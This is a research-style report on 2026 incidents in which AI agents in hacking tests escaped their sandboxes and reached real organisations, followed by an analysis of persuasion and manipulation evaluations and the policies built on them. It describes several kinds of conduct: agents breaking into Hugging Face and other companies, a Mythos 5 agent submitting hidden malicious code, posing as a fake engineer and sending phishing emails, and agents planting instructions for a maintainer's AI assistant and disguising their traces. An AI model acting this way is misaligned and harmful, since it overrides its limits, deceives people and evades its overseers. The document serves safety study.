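It can also reduce what a successful attacker would gain. The companion report to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The first is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access that the task requires. If the display program can't open files, an attacker who takes it over can't open them through it either, whichever bug they used. Two later principles, runtime assurance and interruptibility, concern checking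 an agent while it runs and being able to stop it.

Coral gives an example of limiting losses when Amber describes a company that plans to send out drones to buy and sell goods. She asks whether the drones will carry only a limited part of the company's cash each day, and whether staff will check paper receipts against the accounts every evening. (Amber says they won't.) With both measures in place,

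loss of cash ≤ daily limit × days until someone notices

If the limit is 20,000 dollars and staff notice a theft the same evening, the company can't lose more than 20,000 dollars in cash. That is true whether the thief hacks a drone, talks it into a bad bargain, knocks it out of the sky or uses a method nobody has invented yet. The company only has to trust that the drones can't get hold of more cash and that the thief can't falsify the receipts.

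A reader who commented on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, and who had worked for a consulting company in the field, said that financial firms already work roughly like this. They lose some money to fraud every year and turn down the elaborate precautions their experts would like, because the losses are a tiny fraction of their costs. The reader added that losses a hundred times larger would put the firms out of business, and asked whether the number and power of fraudsters was about to increase suddenly. For firms facing human criminals, the answer has usually been no, but much more capable AI could change that.

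The gatekeeper's laboratory has a harder problem than the drone company, because some of its possible losses don't build up day by day. If the AI copies itself to a computer elsewhere, an evening check will reveal this only when it's too late to undo. For harms like that, the laboratory has to limit what the AI can do between checks.

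## How AI agents exceeded their limits in 2026

In 2026 several AI agents exceeded limits that their developers or testers had set. Most of the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where testers hide secret data on a machine and tell an agent to break in and retrieve it. The agents were supposed to attack only invented targets, but some reached real companies and people. The gatekeeper's claim covers only cases where an AI exceeds its limits by persuading someone, so we can ask whether each incident required persuasion.

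### OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that should have isolated them from the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. OpenAI attributes most of this to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. The channels it names include unauthorised communication and flaws in shared infrastructure, neither of which requires an employee's consent.

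OpenAI asked two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, each from its own sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. At least one agent decided not to take part because it thought another was doing something malicious, but the attack did not depend on its help.

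Fortune (2026) had reported a simpler explanation in July, that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. On either account, the agents were trying to get something from Hugging Face's computers, and they got in without needing to convince its staff of anything or get their approval.

The newsletter Cybersecurity News Digester reported that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI was slower to notice. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. Axios also reported, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments; people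 can overlook such warnings even when no one persuades them to.

A second group of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents, which had been using the wiki as a message board. The posting began in May and lasted three months, according to Paubox, a company blog that relays a Reuters report. The wiki's editors objected and deleted pages, but the agents' posts included instructions for recovering them.

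The editors were firm, in other words, and it made little difference, because anyone could edit the site without their permission.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

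Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company whose web domain had the same name as the imaginary target. The model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop because of this, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

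In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them. The model took credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. It had no prior information about the company and did not have to persuade anyone there, because no employee had made a decision about the package.

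The sixth run involved an unreleased research model. It broke into a company's online application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

In these cases, staff at Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed the machines were offline. No AI had led them to believe this, and a person who is immune to persuasion can still make the same mistake. The models were also wrong about where they were, partly because Anthropic had told them something false.

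Two of the three victims learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the report. In September it disclosed a fourth incident that its own search had missed. By then it had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### An agent tries to persuade a maintainer

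The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a case that looks much more like the gatekeeper's. In late July, it ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents internet access to see what a capable attacker could do, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

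One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. While looking for a way into its target, it found myNetwork, a free program for scanning networks, and wrongly concluded that the program was connected to the exercise. Anyone can propose a change to myNetwork on GitHub, a website where developers share code, but the program's maintainer has to approve it. The agent created an account under a false name and proposed a change that contained hidden harmful code.

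The maintainer was therefore a gatekeeper of a kind, though one who had no idea that an AI was asking.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code first. Reuters (2026) reports that he posted a warning on the project's page, and the agent replied that the change was harmless. The agent then created a second account, in the name of an engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree with the first account and press the maintainer to accept the change. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, shows that the agent planned the timing to make the second opinion look independent.

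Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He asked Claude, a chatbot from the same company as the agent's model, to help him check, then stood by his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

By this report's definitions, the agent attempted manipulation by deception and failed. Demir took the objections seriously enough to doubt himself, and he resisted the manipulation by testing them. The maintainer also had an advantage over the gatekeeper in an AI-box game, who can't consult an outsider halfway through. Because Demir's warning came first, we can't tell whether the maintainer would have spotted the code alone or believed Lena Brandt.

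### What the refusal protected

The maintainer's refusal kept the harmful code out of myNetwork and protected anyone who would have installed it with the next update. Refusing was the right defence against that request because the agent needed the maintainer's approval.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent also emailed the maintainer and another developer, and that some of the emails included harmful downloads. It was trying to obtain their GitHub credentials so it could approve the change itself. If that had worked, the agent could have added the code even if the maintainer kept refusing.

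The agent also posted hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant, which might have acted on them without asking the maintainer. These attempts also failed, but for reasons other than the rejection of the proposed change.

Testing the agent's code carried some risk even for people who distrusted the agent. Demir ran the suspect code in a sandbox to see what it did, and AISI's technical report says that the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. The sandbox limited what the agent could reach. If he had run the code on his everyday computer, he might have lost his own files, even though his suspicion was correct.

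The maintainer also could not do anything about the agent itself. After Demir's warning, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. One agent had posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI stopped the agents because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. It terminated every run within an hour of that alert.

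AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* notes that the agent that attacked Shambaugh for rejecting its code later apologised. However, Bansal's *Rogue AI Agent Infiltrates Fedora Project, Merges Malicious Code via Compromised Credentials* says that an agent manipulated another maintainer into accepting a questionable change to the installer for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. The post is a brief second-hand summary, so it is only weak evidence. If it is accurate, persuasion was again just part of the attack, because the agent was already using a real developer's stolen credentials.

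### Whether the truth would have stopped the agent

While attacking the maintainer, Mythos 5 described them as a "persona", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling the model the truth, replaying the incident for AISI in a simulation with no internet access.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent proposed the harmful change and inserted up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

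Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually described the attack as harmful and outside its task when asked. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 could judge correctly and still not act on its judgement, like the models that rated a bad adviser's suggestions poorly and followed them anyway. When it got the answer wrong, its reasoning was also poor. In 90% of its replies about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid reasons, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have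 made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they describe their evidence for that cause as relatively indirect.

A laboratory therefore can't rely on persuading an agent to stop or on the gatekeeper resisting the agent's persuasion.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. Although the test was built around an incident of social engineering, agents sometimes delivered the code without first influencing a human reviewer, and some models delivered code more often than they influenced a reviewer.

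When they held back from attacking, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several other models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. For those three, a low rate of attacks may reflect the obstacles more than the model's own restraint, and it could rise if the obstacles were removed.

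The newest Claude models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because those models often suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra had a high rate, but it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently if it believed it was using the real internet.

### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Channel | Was a person a target? | What ended it |
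|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Software flaws | No | Hugging Face's security team |
| OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki | A website anyone could edit | No, though its editors objected | Unclear; outside researchers later traced the posts |
| Opus 4.7, four test runs | An internet connection left open by mistake | No | No known intervention; Anthropic found the runs later |
| Mythos 5 and the software registry | The same open connection, then a public registry | No | The registry's security systems removed the package |
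| Anthropic's research model | The same open connection | No | The model stopped when it decided the target was real |
| Mythos 5 and the myNetwork maintainer | Persuasion, email and an AI coding assistant | Yes | The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI shut down the runs |
| An OpenClaw agent and Shambaugh | Other people's opinion of him | Yes | The code stayed out, and the agent later apologised |

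In the first five rows, nobody had to be persuaded. Both people in the last two rows refused, and each refusal kept unwanted code out of a project.

None of the agents in the hacking tests got internet access by persuading an overseer. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws, Anthropic's had access by accident, and AISI had given its agents access on purpose. A gatekeeper immune to persuasion would have made no difference in any of these cases unless she was also responsible for checking the network.

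### How far the evidence goes

Seven incidents are too few to estimate how often agents rely on persuasion, and most come from tests in which agents were told to hack. Agents with that instruction will look for software flaws first, whereas an agent that negotiates contracts might try persuading people first.

The myNetwork case suggests one reason an agent can turn to people. AISI had given some agents the wrong instructions, so they believed the challenge had no solution within the rules. This fits the pattern of attackers switching to another channel when one is closed. But the wrong instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed.

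Safeguards were also weaker than usual. Anthropic says the protections on its released models would have blocked what its agents did, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the attack. Both are companies' claims about their own products. Järviniemi and colleagues note, as a reason for caution, that Anthropic found one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the registry incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

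The agents in the tests showed no sign of wanting to harm a particular person. A Hugging Face employee said the one he studied "wasn't trying to break things", and AISI concluded that its agent was trying to complete its task. The agent picked the maintainer by mistake. These agents were therefore less dangerous than an adversary that has chosen its victim and keeps looking for a way to hurt them. But the agent Demir argued with lied to him under two names, even though it had no interest in him.

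Most of what we know comes from the organisations whose agents or tests were at fault. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and studied a period that began no earlier than 26 June, although CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI also failed to disclose the wiki episode for weeks. METR wants outside investigators to be able to examine whether training caused such behaviour and whether an agent would have done something worse. The Decoder says such investigations could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

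The table omits incidents that nobody noticed, which may differ from those it includes. When an agent argues with a person in public, a witness may complain, as Demir did. A company that loses data through an open connection may never find out, so the reports could exaggerate the role of persuasion. They could also understate it, because people who don't realize an agent has deceived them have no reason to report it.

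## What persuasion and manipulation evaluations measure

Luck helped Demir catch an agent lying to a maintainer. Developers would rather learn how persuasive a model is before they release it, so they and outside researchers run evaluations in which a model tries to influence someone under controlled conditions. How much a low score should reassure the gatekeeper depends on how the testers arrived at it.

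### How a test produces a score

A tester needs someone for the model to persuade. Volunteers from a survey website give the most direct evidence, but they cost money, and trying to talk them into terrorism would be unethical. Many tests therefore use a simulated persuadee, a second AI model playing a person.

The tester then gives the model a goal, such as winning support for a policy, selling a food supplement, obtaining money or getting the other party to say a particular word.

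Most studies with human participants score the model by asking participants for their views before and after the conversation. Others have onlookers rate the conversation. In *This House Debates AI*, five people rated each of 100 debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 and 20 experienced debaters, and the model won 51.2%. A win doesn't show that the model changed anyone's mind, because a rater can think one side argued better and still keep her own opinion.

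A score also needs a baseline. Changing 30% of people's minds is a striking result for a model if a leaflet changes only 10%, but not if the leaflet also changes 30%.

These scores measure efficacy, or how often a model's attempts at influence succeed. Propensity, or how often it makes such attempts, must be measured separately, because a model may be persuasive but seldom try, or try often and fail.

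### Ten thousand people and one model

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured both in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

Each participant began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, people in the UK and the US divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which argued for one side without admitting that this was its goal. For half of these people, Gemini had instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, it had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone.

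Participants then gave their view again and could act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could also commit up to a few dollars of their own bonus to a cause, an investment or a supplement. The causes, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards, but participants believed their money was at stake.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured. If a participant already leaned that way, they counted the belief as strengthened when it moved at least half of the remaining distance. They reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 would mean that Gemini did no better than the cards. In finance, 327 of the 502 people who started on the other side flipped after talking to Gemini with manipulative instructions, compared with 153 of the 435 who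 read cards. The odds of flipping were 327/175, or 1.87, with Gemini and 153/282, or 0.54, with the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

In each cell below, the first figure is for Gemini with manipulative instructions and the second is for Gemini without them.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
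| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini clearly changed beliefs about policy and finance, but it had less effect on what people did. It made people significantly more likely to commit money only in finance, where 62% staked some of their bonus after the manipulative version, compared with 52% after the cards. In health, Gemini without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

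The largest ratio in the table, 4.76 for finance, is high largely because the baseline there is low. The study's counts imply that Gemini with manipulative instructions strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible participants in finance, 56% in public policy and 59% in health. The baseline cards did so for only 17% in finance, against 47% in policy and 58% in health. Gemini therefore appears most effective in finance even though it strengthened beliefs least often there. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the baselines may explain part of the differences between topics.

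The researchers measured propensity by having another AI model look for eight manipulative techniques in Gemini's replies about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to act. The instructions did make Gemini more effective on some outcomes in finance and health, so propensity sometimes goes with efficacy, but not consistently enough for a developer to infer one from the other.

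Participants were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it disparaged other groups of people. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

The count of manipulative replies is also rough. The AI judge agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but its accuracy fell to 57% on a set weighted towards difficult ones. The efficacy figures include people whom Gemini persuaded by fair argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call the measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

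Results from one country didn't carry over well to another. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but committed money more often, so ranking the countries by belief change alone would have given the wrong order for money commitments.

### Experts as the baseline

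Outperforming a set of cards is a modest achievement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, set a much higher standard in the experiments mentioned earlier, which compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers.

In the debating experiments, people rated their support out of 100 for a British policy before and after a conversation, without being told whether their partner was human. Talking to AI shifted their ratings about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. This effect was 6 points larger than the human debaters', and 4 points larger than theirs after they had practised with a coaching tool.

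The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. The number of claims a group of persuaders made was a better predictor of how persuasive the group was than the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were wrong. Rational persuasion is supposed to offer evidence that the target can examine. Participants could examine the AI's claims, but 37 in about a quarter of an hour is a lot to check.

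The fundraising experiment measured donations of real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. Such decay would be a serious problem for a political campaign, but it would not hinder an AI that needs the gatekeeper's consent only once.

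Average effects also don't show how much responses vary from person to person, which a gatekeeper needs to know. If the average shift is 14 points, everyone might have moved by 14 points, in which case a person who began firmly opposed would still refuse. Or one person in seven might have moved from 0 to 100 while the others stayed where they were. An AI that could talk to many gatekeepers would soon succeed in the second case but hardly ever in the first.

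An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that smaller models need testing too. It tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that the study involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, and that extra training could make very small, freely available models as persuasive as huge commercial ones. A low score therefore applies only to the version the researchers tested.

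### Nine tests that disagree

If persuasiveness were a single ability, different tests should rank models similarly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) checked this by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models. Wherever a test needed a simulated persuadee or a judge, the study used the same two models.

Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

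To measure agreement, Dementaviciute and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. When no models are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places on the two tests. It equals 1 if the orders are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The mean over all pairs of the eight reliable tests was 0.25. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's place typically differs by about five between one test and another. If the orders were unrelated, the typical difference would be about six.

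Random noise explains little of the disagreement between the eight tests, because each test gave consistent results when the researchers split its items in half. The tests agreed somewhat about the weakest models, but for the five most advanced models, which matter most to regulators, the mean correlation between tests was 0.00.

Whether tests agree seems to depend on the kind of task. Scores on five tests that mostly call for open argument agreed moderately with one another, with a mean correlation of 0.56. Models that did well on tests of knowledge and following instructions generally did better on these five too. Scores on three tests of manipulation did not agree with those five or with one another. With only eight tests, though, this pattern could be due to chance.

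### Unwilling or unable

Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. When they excluded refusals instead, the mean correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

They found an even larger effect in a test that asks a model to write a paragraph supporting a false statement. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of defending it. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models. We can write the score approximately as

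score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempted

GPT-5.6 Sol would then score about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that declined only 12% of the tasks, as the most compliant one did, and persuaded at the median rate would score about 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%, despite being the weaker persuader.

A low score can therefore indicate good safeguards, but it is poor evidence that a model couldn't manipulate someone. The model's willingness to manipulate may change if an attacker rewords the request or retrains the model, or if the model has an aim of its own. Developers can measure ability more directly by testing a version that has not had its final safety training.

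*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measures only a model's willingness to persuade. The test, from the research organisation FAR.AI, instructs a model to persuade a user on topics ranging from harmless opinions about cake to recruiting for terrorism, and records whether it tries. When FAR.AI first ran the test in 2025, many leading models would argue for a crime even though they refused nearly every direct request to help commit one.

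By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro almost always did, although its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in only 35% of cases. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, including one that told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time.

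The reasoning setting also made a difference. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one, while the other two models stayed near zero on both. So even a measurement of willingness may hold only for one setting of one model.

Kowal and colleagues also criticised Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google found that the model manipulated more often than earlier ones, but saw no evidence that it did so more effectively. Kowal and colleagues replied that the odds of changing someone's belief had on average roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the study had too few participants to tell whether the increase was real. They think Gemini 3 Pro probably is more effective. That is a weak inference because the margins of error are so wide, but it would be no safer to infer that nothing had changed.

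### Getting a word without changing a mind

In MakeMeSay, one of the nine tests, a model can win without convincing the target of anything. OpenAI reported results from this game when it released o1 in 2024. In the version Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the tested model receives a secret codeword and chats with a simulated person for 15 rounds. The model wins if the simulated person says the codeword first and can't identify it afterwards.

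Suppose the codeword is "kettle". The model might ask what the target does first in the morning, and the target might say they put the kettle on. The target has answered a friendly question truthfully and hasn't changed any opinion, but has said the codeword because they didn't know it mattered.

The game still counts as a test of manipulation, because the model wins by bypassing the target's judgement, as in the earlier example where the AI asks the gatekeeper for the time so that an accomplice can act at the right moment. The gatekeeper's determination never to connect the machine wouldn't help in either case. Suspicion might, because a target who works out the model's goal can guess the codeword and stop the model from winning.

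A companion game, MakeMePay, does require the target to make a decision. The model plays a con artist and has ten rounds to get a donation from a simulated person with $100. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, so its low scores on both are almost no evidence of how well it would play.

If a developer reported both results as "persuasion", it would be combining a test of whether the target gives in to a request with a test of whether the target notices the request.

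### What the tests have been good for

The tests are still useful despite these limits. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had control groups and opponents who could win cash prizes, so a gatekeeper now has much less reason to assume that skilled humans are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations.

Tests can also show when a new model is less careful than the last, as Gemini 3 Pro was. Ordinary tests of whether a model helps with crimes might not have shown this decline. The near-zero rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can fix the problem, at least for requests like those in the test.

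The experiments with debaters suggest that a laboratory could defend against persuasion by shortening the AI's answers and slowing them down. It could not have learned this from a single overall score.

High scores are also easier to interpret than low ones. A high score against a fair baseline shows that the model can persuade real people, but a low score may result from a refusal, a badly chosen task, participants who are hard to persuade, or a lack of skill.

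Simulating the people being persuaded can change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with an AI playing the part, the share of Gemini's replies that contained manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with manipulative instructions and from 8.8% to 22.3% without them. This problem is separate from whether simulated people respond as humans do. Still, simulations let researchers study requests that they could never try on people, and repeat the same test on every new model.

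### From a score to a compromised gatekeeper

A persuasion score supplies only one part of what the gatekeeper's laboratory would need to estimate its risk. The chance of a compromise through conversation is roughly

chance that the AI tries × chance that it reaches someone with enough authority × chance that this person gives way

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which makes the risk 1%. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would raise the risk to 2%. But if the AI acquires an aim that makes it certain to try, the risk rises to 10% even if it is no more persuasive. A score that mixes ability with willingness can't be used in this calculation, because the first chance depends on willingness and the last on ability.

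| What the risk depends on | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI means to act against someone | Kowal and colleagues record whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative replies from a model that has a hidden goal. In both cases the researchers supplied the goal. |
| Whom it chooses | The researchers choose, usually at random. |
| How long it has | Usually one conversation, with a median of 14 minutes in the debating experiments. |
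| What the target can authorise | A signature on a petition, a few dollars of bonus, or $100 of imaginary money. |
| What else the AI can do | Nothing, because the model can only send messages. |

Intent is the hardest of these to test, because a model that persuades when a researcher tells it to shows only that it is obedient. The gatekeeper has to worry about an AI that pursues a goal its developers never asked for, and a model that refuses every instruction to persuade might still try to persuade her without being told to.

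An adversary can also look for the easiest target, whereas the tests measure the effect on an average one. Results from a test in which models tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat suggest that this difference could matter. The models' rankings with an easily persuaded character and a resistant one had a correlation of −0.30. That figure is uncertain because each model had only 40 conversations with each character, but it gives no reason to expect that the model that is best at persuading the public will also be best at persuading a stubborn gatekeeper.

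The easiest target of persuasion may be another AI, which studies of human volunteers don't test. Robinson and colleagues describe an agent in the Hugging Face incident that wrote in its recorded reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. When another agent posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. Such weakness can depend heavily on the task. Bad advice cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points when it was browsing websites, but by only 10 when it was choosing code.

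The experiments don't show whether longer contact makes persuasion stronger or weaker, because the participants were talking to strangers. A gatekeeper may talk to the same AI every working day for years, and she might come to trust it or grow tired of its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the persuasive effects or add to them.

We also don't know how people respond when much more depends on their answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may differ for higher stakes. Someone who gives away 21 pence after a pleasant chat may be far more careful when deciding whether to connect a dangerous machine. The score could therefore overstate the risk from the gatekeeper while understating the risk from a junior technician who doesn't realise how much depends on his permission.

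All these tests exclude the other channels by design. A persuasion test would have scored the myNetwork agent's attempt to persuade the maintainer, but would have given the agent no chance to try to get anyone's credentials.

### How the scores enter company rules and law

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Persuasion now falls under OpenAI's policies on how people may use its products and how its models should behave, so a high persuasion score doesn't by itself trigger the framework's safeguards. Removing the category was not a finding that the models had become less persuasive.

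A few months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by introducing a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model may need extra safeguards. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) called the level exploratory and presented the study by Akbulut and colleagues as part of the same effort. The company has kept the level. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the version of 17 April 2026 still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

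A misuse threshold fits the studies of Gemini fairly well, because they measured what happens when somebody instructs a model to influence members of the public. It fits poorly when the concern is whether an AI can persuade its gatekeeper, the one person who guards it. An AI that has small effects on millions of people could be dangerous by Google's definition yet never persuade its gatekeeper, while an AI without such large-scale effects might succeed.

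The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, such as subliminal techniques, only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, according to Akbulut and colleagues. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, covers models rather than particular uses of them. Dementaviciute and colleagues write that companies that follow it agree to check their most advanced models for several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation.

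That commitment makes the choice of test important, since results from the nine tests were least consistent for the most capable models. A provider could report a low score from one test when another would have given a high one. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks the provider used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. They also recommend that providers use several tasks that match the risk in question, and report refusals separately from success so that a regulator can distinguish a model that can't manipulate people from one that declined to do so during the test.

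## Safeguards that do not depend on an overseer's judgement

Even a perfect persuasion test supports only the claim that the gatekeeper would notice what the AI was doing and refuse. The laboratory could also try to show that the damage would be limited even if the AI is hostile and the gatekeeper is mistaken.

### Two claims and the evidence for them

To support the first claim, the laboratory needs evidence that the gatekeeper recognises a dangerous request even when it looks routine, and that she would still refuse it after years of talking to a persuader as able as the AI. It also has to show that nothing harmful can happen without her approval.

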